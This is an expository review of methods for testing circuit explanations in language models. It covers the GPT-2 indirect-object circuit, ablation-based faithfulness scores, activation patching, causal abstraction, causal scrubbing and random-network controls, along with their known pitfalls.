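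The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and they measured performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

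### The indirect-object circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. They attribute this to 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Claimed job |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
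| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repetition, and pass on the position too |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the position to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are out of action |

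They tested many of these roles separately. To check that name movers copy names, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They left out other checks for lack of time, such as whether the weights of the duplicate token heads copy positions.

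The account covers only attention heads. GPT-2 also has layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, and the tests of the circuit left them all intact. Removing every MLP layer except the first makes the model fail at the task. The claim that the rest of the network does not matter therefore applies only to the other attention heads.

### Editing weights and inputs

Olah and colleagues proposed testing circuits by editing their weights. For this circuit, an experimenter could reverse the sign of the weights through which a name mover head writes its output. If the account is right, the head should then lower the score of "Mary" instead of raising it.

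Editing the input can also test a circuit claim. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the right answer again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part about the gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is a success for the account, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the account.

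A successful edit shows that a layer can change a model's answer, but not that the layer normally provides the answer. Meng and colleagues developed a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that a model gives a new answer to a factual prompt, for instance placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) discusses a finding by Hase and colleagues that such edits also work in layers that do not seem to store the fact, and explains this by arguing that an edit can create a new pathway through the layer.

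### Ablating everything outside the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit is enough by ablating all the other heads. They replaced each activation with its average over sentences containing three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, including that a name should come next, but remove the information about which name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues chose this method over setting activations to zero because later components may rely on the usual average, and because they found that zeroing gave noisy results.

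With only the circuit intact, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original. Wang and colleagues call a circuit's ability to match the full model's performance faithfulness. Faithfulness alone is weak evidence, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Leaving out the negative heads, which lower the score of the right answer, probably helped.

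They therefore added a test of completeness. Suppose a network contains two copies of a circuit, either of which can do the task alone. One copy would look perfectly faithful, although it is only half the mechanism. To detect the missing copy, an experimenter removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full network. If the circuit is complete, performance should drop by about the same amount in both, whereas a network with a spare copy will keep working.

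The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but failed when they searched for the sets that maximized the gap. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets found by the search mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

The remaining criterion, minimality, requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head, the experimenters looked for other heads to remove first so that removing that head would then change the logit difference. Every head passed, but the test was lenient because a change of 1% of the original logit difference was enough and they could choose which other heads to remove.

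### What a faithfulness score depends on

Later researchers often use a normalized score:

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated)

Here "full" is the intact network's logit difference, "circuit" is the logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, and "ablated" is the logit difference with everything ablated. Suppose the three values are 3.5, 3.2 and 0.5. The score is (3.2 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 2.7/3.0 = 0.90. With another ablation method, the circuit value might be 2.5 and the ablated value −0.5, which gives a score of (2.5 + 0.5)/(3.5 + 0.5) = 3.0/4.0 = 0.75. The same circuit in the same network would therefore pass a threshold of 0.8 with the first method and fail it with the second.

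*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs this score with a simpler version of completeness, which applies the same formula after ablating the circuit itself. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

The score also depends on which components the experimenter leaves intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the formula to score a set of MLP neurons. It leaves every attention head and the early MLP layers running when it measures the circuit, but removes them in its fully ablated baseline. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above zero.

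Scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that a score can exceed 1 when the components outside the circuit on balance suppress the answer. That paper also describes small circuits that reproduced a prediction almost perfectly. Ablating these circuits left much of the predicted word's probability intact, evidently because other pathways supported the same word.

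Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then varied the test of the indirect-object circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
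| Replace activations with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token, instead of sparing the circuit's heads only at the tokens where they are said to matter | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when computing the replacement | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than for the other order |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

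To see how the last change works, suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The actual scores for individual sentences varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average, but not on many individual sentences.

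Some of these differences arise because the methods test different claims. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) destroys the information. So the connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not when activations are swapped between inputs, even though the program is fully known.

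Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task. For the indirect-object circuit, zero ablation suits someone who wants to explain how the model comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation suits someone who takes that for granted. This is a good defence of some disagreements between scores, but not of those that come from how many sentences are averaged or whether averaging comes before dividing, because those choices have nothing to do with what the circuit is supposed to explain.

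Since then, researchers have mostly tried to report more than one number. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarizes the curve in two ways. Suppose the scores at three equally spaced sizes are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Their average is 0.9 and roughly measures how well the circuits perform. Their average distance from 1 is 0.23 and measures how closely the circuits resemble the model. The score of 1.2 improves the first measure and worsens the second. The shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used both measures.

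*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes a fixed set of heads and reports its effect under several interventions, without assuming that one of them is correct. Different interventions sometimes give the same result. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies how a model learns from examples to add one to every sum, zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method all removed the behaviour completely. Some papers, including *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compare circuits with random ones of the same size, and others apply significance tests.

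### Patching in particular information

Activation patching is a better test of what a component does than ablation, because it can insert a particular piece of false information rather than just remove information. Wang and colleagues claim that the induction and duplicate token heads pass on the position of the first "John", rather than the name itself. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where the position was different, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. If the heads had been passing on the name, the results should have been the other way round.

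They also used a refined version called path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another. When they changed what the name movers received from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary", as the account predicts.

The direction of patching affects what an experiment can show. An experimenter can start from the normal sentence and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a sentence with other names, so that information about the normal sentence can reach the output only through the circuit. Alternatively, the experimenter can start from the sentence with other names and patch in the circuit's normal activations. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored information can then also flow through connections outside the circuit, so success is weaker evidence about whether those connections matter.

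### Comparing the network with an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter approach, causal abstraction, which compares the network with a proposed algorithm variable by variable. The researcher writes down the algorithm, matches each variable to a place in the network, and makes the same change in the algorithm and the network. In an interchange intervention, this change gives a variable the value it has on another input.

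One step in the proposed algorithm for the indirect-object task determines whether the repeated name comes first. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name, "John", comes second, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". In "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to", the repeated name, "Anna", comes first, so the algorithm outputs the second name, "Tom". If the researcher copies this step's value from Anna's sentence into Mary's, the algorithm will wrongly output "John". The network should also output "John" when the researcher copies the matching activation. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network's answer matches the altered algorithm's.

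A variable may correspond to a direction in activation space instead of a single component. Distributed alignment search finds such directions by adjusting them to make the interchanges succeed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied it to GPT-2 small. They tested a direction in the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Interchanges along this direction after layer 8 succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 4% for a direction in that layer's MLP activations.

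Wu and colleagues also looked for the variable in single heads of layer 8, two of which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. Each head scored 0% alone, and the two together scored under 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that all the heads in the layer contribute. This suggests that Wang and colleagues divided the roles among heads too neatly, but the measure also understates what single heads contribute, because a head scores zero if it moves the logit difference halfway towards the wrong name without changing the answer.

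A high score supports only the algorithm that the researcher tested. Wu and colleagues give the example of an "algorithm" that just returns the answer, which fits any network that produces the answer. Researchers also have to choose which matches between network and algorithm to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a poor choice can miss real structure. But a flexible enough match can align any algorithm with any network, even one with random weights.

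### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 paper from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, proposes a test that simultaneously makes every replacement that a hypothesis permits. Its example is a network that takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the results, and component C does not matter.

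Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7). The hypothesis implies that A's activation could be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without hurting performance, because the first number in both inputs is greater than 3. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's can come from any input. The experimenter makes all these replacements together, choosing each source input at random, then works backward through the network, taking the inputs to A and B from other sources as well. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

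Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing internal activations with activations from other inputs, wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter, and measuring how much performance remains. A vague hypothesis has difficulty passing because it permits almost any replacement. To rule out arbitrary replacements of a component's activations, the researcher has to state what information the component carries. Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, using a scale from 0%, the result of shuffling the correct answers, to 100%, the network's normal performance. Two pairs of claims about the mechanism scored 88% and 84%, and all three claims together scored 72%. In another model, a simple account of induction heads scored 35%, which rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow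 through several more paths.

Nobody has a good way to interpret these percentages. One of the developers wrote in a comment a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and suggested judging explanations by practical tasks instead, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Another commenter, apparently Buck Shlegeris, reported "mediocre results" for the indirect-object circuit and said that such findings led the group to give up interpretability research. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained with most weights set to zero to make circuits easier to find, and even these circuits fell short of the standard.

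A hypothesis can also pass when it is wrong. The test cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It also cannot distinguish "greater than 3" from "not greater than 3", because it only checks which inputs a component treats alike, and both properties sort the inputs into the same two groups. A hypothesis that ignores heads like the negative name movers may score too well, because scrambling a component that lowers the right answer's probability can offset performance lost elsewhere.

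### States the network never enters

All these tests assume that the altered network still works in its normal way. Suppose a unit's activation is always 0 or 10. Replacing it with its average, 5, gives later layers a value that no real input produces, and they may respond to it abnormally. Using the unit's activation from another input avoids that problem for a single unit, but changing several units at once can still create combinations that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use.

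An ablation may not remove the signal it targets. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied models that judge statements true or false. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. Fixing it at 4, halfway between, removes the distinction. Fixing it at 0 pushes it past the value for "false", so a true statement receives an exaggerated "false" signal. They describe each ablation as a dose. With zero, mean and random replacement, the size of that dose depends on the data rather than on the experimenter's choice.

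### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues named eight of the compensating heads backup name movers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a larger model. When they removed one attention layer, another increased its effect.

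*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses subtraction to estimate how much the rest of the network compensates for an ablated head. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up about 0.3. So a head can contribute a lot even when ablating it lowers the logit only slightly.

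It is puzzling that a model should have spare parts for damage it never suffers in use. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 acquired them because its training switched off random components, a technique called dropout. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of these parts are not spare. In their account, a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own part + slope × dose

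Suppose a later component's contribution equals its own part plus a slope times the dose of signal from an earlier component, where a dose of 1 is the normal signal and 0 is no signal. If the own part is 1 and the slope is −3, the later component contributes −2 in the intact network and +1 after the signal is ablated. Its contribution rises because it was already counteracting the signal in the intact network, and the ablation removed that signal, but it looks as if the component is compensating for the loss.

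This account could be proved wrong, because a component that switched on only in an emergency would not follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to measurements at three doses, then tested them at two doses in between. The typical error was within 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence that much of what looks like backup is opposition that was present all along, but three heads did not follow the line, and most of the work concerned one true-or-false task.

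### Patching through an unused pathway

Patching a single direction carries another risk, which Makelov and colleagues demonstrate in a tiny network. For an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output is x, and it comes through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input, but nothing uses it. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

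Suppose an experimenter runs the network on x = 1, giving (1, 0, 1), and patches it with the run on x = 5, giving (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁. The patch splits this difference between h₁ and h₂, adding 2 to each, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched h₃. The patch succeeds because h₁ varies with the input and h₂ affects the output, although neither carries the signal in normal use.

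Makelov and colleagues looked for this in the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find directions in the layer-8 MLP and in the residual stream after it, then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later weights map to zero. A 100% fall in the logit difference would mean that the two names had equal logits.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
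|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| A direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on activity that the network normally ignores, and patching the whole layer had no such effect. Even after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, there was still a direction with a stronger effect. The residual-stream direction passed the same check, so the problem does not affect every patched direction.

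Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because they regard a 4% success rate as a failure to find anything rather than a misleading success. They also point out that a large fall in the logit difference need not change the answer. If a patch lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model still outputs "Mary". Makelov and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection by arguing that several components often carry the same signal, so three that each achieve half the change would together reverse the answer.

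Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good directions. When they applied it to h₃ in the tiny network, removing the ignored part reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8, although h₃ is the real pathway. That drop occurs because the remaining direction is left at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. Either way, the check cannot separate the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' general point. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, and base their argument on real models, where a layer and the stream that bypasses it are separate parts.

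Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the dispute easier to test by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, but some interventions could activate them, and switching them off showed which successes depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they planted three kinds of pathway that drive some neurons outside their normal range. Between 81% and 100% of distributed alignment search's successes then came mainly through the planted pathways. Checking that the patched activation looked normal did not help, because on this task patches that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine patches were.

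In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most obvious directions, where about 30% of successes on one grammar task showed signs of an unused pathway. These results suggest that the problem is rare in ordinary use, but the detector can miss it. It detected 80–94% of wrong-pathway successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was abnormal.

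### Which failures count against the circuit

A failed test refutes a circuit claim only if the intervention did what the experimenter intended. Different results bear on different parts of the claim.

| Result | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit fails under zero ablation but works under mean ablation | A claim that it also handles the background of the task | Whether it does the narrower task |
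| The circuit and the full network diverge after losing the same heads | The claim that nothing outside matters | Whether the named heads do their jobs |
| Ablating a head changes nothing | The claim that the network needs it | Whether the network normally uses it |
| Changing the information a head is said to carry has no effect, even with known backups ablated | The head's claimed job | Whether it carries something else |
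| A patch works only through activity that later layers ignore | The patch as evidence | Whether the information is somewhere else |

A low causal-scrubbing score usually refutes the hypothesis as stated, because the replacements should preserve performance if the hypothesis is true. However, the score does not show which part of the hypothesis is wrong, and some replacements may lower performance only because together they put the network in an unnatural state. Researchers can investigate by making the replacements in stages and noting where performance drops.

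For the indirect-object circuit, the gap of 3.09 counts against completeness, because Wang and colleagues chose the ablation method themselves and used it on both sides of the comparison. Adding the missing components might repair the account, but the new circuit would need its own search for sets of heads that break it. The claim that name movers copy names rests on their weights and attention, so the gap does not refute it. The claim about backup heads is less secure. If a backup head is one that does nothing until the name movers fail, then finding that it opposes them in the intact model refutes the description, even though the ablation results seemed to support it.

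## Random-network controls and rival explanations

An explanation can pass an intervention test and still be wrong. The test may be so easy that even an explanation of an untrained network would pass, or several explanations that contradict each other may all pass. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights helps show whether the test is too easy. Finding out whether a rival explanation would have done as well is harder, because someone has to think of the rival.

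### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations for networks that contain no relevant mechanism.

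The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It ran 300 film-review sentences through the random network and looked for directions in each layer that correlated with whether the review was favourable. Several passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which about one test in 20 would pass by chance alone. In a hypothetical search of 260 directions, about 13 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/260, or about 0.0002. The paper deliberately omits the correction and says its correlations probably wouldn't survive one.

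That correction does not help when the network really contains the information but did not learn it. A simple classifier trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own fairly consistent activations, so the classifier can learn which activations go with "awful" and which with "wonderful". Its above-chance score is therefore not evidence that training taught BERT anything about sentiment.

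### Scoring random networks

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many random networks and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If a classifier reaches 85% accuracy on the trained network and two of 20 random networks do at least as well, p = 3/21, or about 0.14, which is too high to count as evidence of learning. If none of the 20 does as well, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest value 20 random networks can give and is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks, the smallest value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The rule adds 1 because, if training had made no difference, the trained network would be one more random draw, and each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest.

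At a threshold of 0.05, a random network can still pass this test up to one time in 20, and more often if the researcher tests several layers and reports the best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore overstates when it says that no dead-salmon artifacts can remain if the control randomizes all the weights. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and reaching it takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network also corrects for testing several layers, and it needs fewer random networks.

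The paper tried the test on three properties that classifiers can read from activations, using 100 random networks each time:

| Property | What the control randomizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | All weights | Every layer beats guessing, but none clearly beats the random networks |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
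| Latitude and longitude of places, in the language model Pythia-160M | All layers after the embeddings | The last layers beat the random networks |

An embedding is the list of numbers that a model assigns to a token before the first layer. In the third experiment, embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers kept it slightly higher. So Pythia's layers add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

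The meaning of a success therefore depends on the control. Pythia's embeddings are also learned in training, so a control that keeps them tests only what the later layers contribute. Other controls randomize a single block of the network, shuffle the correct answers, or use a half-trained copy. BERT's failure to significantly beat the random networks on sentiment shows that the classifier's accuracy is poor evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead grew in its later layers and a larger experiment might have found a significant difference.

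### Features in random transformers

The same control has raised doubts about the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and used each feature's label to judge which markings were correct. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

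A further control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The label scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that they depend heavily on tokens having consistent embeddings. A random network produces similar activations whenever "Tuesday" appears in its input, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and the label "the word Tuesday" will be correct. Such a label can pass every test of what activates the feature without showing that the network has learned anything about days.

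Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on one token. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to all seven days has log₂ 7, or about 2.8. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models it was usually lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. But entropy can't replace the label scores, because it was also high in the control with new embeddings, where the features had no consistent meaning.

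Two earlier studies did find differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found them in label scores for single-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, which is consistent with the single-layer result. They respond to the chess result by arguing that useful concepts in chess need not be rare in the way that most words are. How well these measures distinguish trained models from random ones therefore seems to depend on the size of the model and the kind of data.

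A defender of autoencoders could also say that a random network does perform a simple computation, passing on information about words, and that the autoencoder describes it correctly. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility. They argue only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders find learned features in trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reached a similar result by randomizing parts of the autoencoder instead of the network.

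Random networks are a suitable control for only some measures. One common score measures how well a language model still predicts text when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A random network predicts text very badly with or without the replacement, so its score is uninformative.

### Circuits that pass by accident

A circuit test can also be too easy to pass because of how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied flyvis, a model of motion vision in the fruit fly. Its wiring follows a map of the connections between 64 types of cell in the fly's brain, and training sets the connection strengths. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could detect the direction of moving stripes without the rest of the network. A set passed if it matched the full model on at least six of eight short clips.

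When Dhawan set all other connections to zero, the search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models tested. When Dhawan instead held the other connections at their average on the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. But only three of these sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The average current on a clip of stripes moving right carries information about the direction, so the "ablated" connections were still providing that information to the output. Averages over other clips, which Dhawan used for the main results, avoid this particular problem.

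Beating random circuits doesn't show that a circuit is good enough either. In each of flyvis's 50 trained versions, Dhawan tested whether the cell types that biologists assign to motion vision could preserve the tuning of eight kinds of motion-detecting cell. In 35 versions, they scored higher than all 20 random sets of the same size, which gives p = 1/21 in each. But 989 of the 1,000 random draws scored 0 out of 8, so a score of 1 was usually enough to beat all 20. The biologists' circuit reached the pass mark of 6 in only four versions.

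### Counting the explanations of a small network

More than one explanation can pass a test that random networks fail. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Likewise, an explanation is non-identifiable if incompatible rivals fit the evidence equally well.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every subgraph of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

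An invented neuron shows how one circuit can have so many readings:

| Inputs | Activation | If "on" means above 0.25 | If "on" means above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | On | Off |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | On | Off |
| 1, 1 | 1 | On | On |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one. Choosing a threshold for one neuron limits the choices for the neurons that take its output as input, but many combinations remain.

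The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry its intermediate steps. XOR has several algorithms. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the answers. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both fit the network, and the researchers found 159 ways to locate them in it with perfect accuracy.

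The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm could be located rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

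These totals overstate the number of real rivals, because a circuit plus a harmless extra neuron counts as another circuit, and the full network counts too. But the search left out readings in which several neurons together represent one gate. The networks are also tiny. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but nobody can do such a count in a language model. The experiments still show that perfect scores on these tests can't guarantee a unique explanation.

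### A mapping that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's variables only along directions in activation space, which it finds by rotating that space. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated mappings between network and algorithm, as long as they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the claim empty. With unrestricted mappings, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

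- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation can lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough mapping can act as a lookup table. When an experimenter swaps a variable between two inputs, the mapping can identify both inputs, compute what the algorithm would answer, and return activations that make the network give that answer. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the mapping computed the answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data.

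They therefore also tried to learn such mappings in practice, using the indirect-object task and an algorithm that checks whether the repeated name comes first. With small reversible neural networks as mappings, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. They measured accuracy on held-out examples, so ordinary testing on new data would not have exposed the problem. A random-network control would have exposed it, because if all 20 random networks also score 100%, p = 21/21 = 1.

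Allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations, gives the claim empirical content again. In the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, rotations fitted the algorithm almost perfectly only after full training, and their accuracy broadly followed the model's own performance. The most flexible mapping fitted at every stage of training, including long before the model had learned the task. A good score with a rotation therefore depends on how training has changed the network.

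Under this restriction, a test may miss information that a network stores in ways no rotation can isolate. In another network, which compares two pairs of items, rotations worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, while flexible mappings worked almost perfectly in all three. The third layer may store the same information in a curved form, or the flexible mapping may be computing that information itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. In practice, though, flexible mappings don't fit every algorithm. One algorithm for this network, which copies the first item, stayed at about 50% with every mapping they tried, probably because even the flexible one was too small.

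### Different circuits for one behaviour

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and should answer D. They built the sequences from tokens of four frequencies, plus a mixture. They then extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models by repeatedly removing connections that hardly affected the output.

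To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 54, for example, have a similarity of 54/146, or 0.37. In the largest model, circuits for tokens of different frequencies also had an average similarity of 0.37. Circuits extracted from new samples of the same frequency averaged only 0.39, so most of the difference came from the extraction, and the low similarity is weak evidence that rare and common tokens use different mechanisms.

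To test what the differing connections do, the researchers then started with the connections that all five conditions share and added those found for only one frequency. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on tokens of that frequency and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. Across the five models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. If the added connections had served a mechanism for rare tokens alone, they should have helped much less with common ones.

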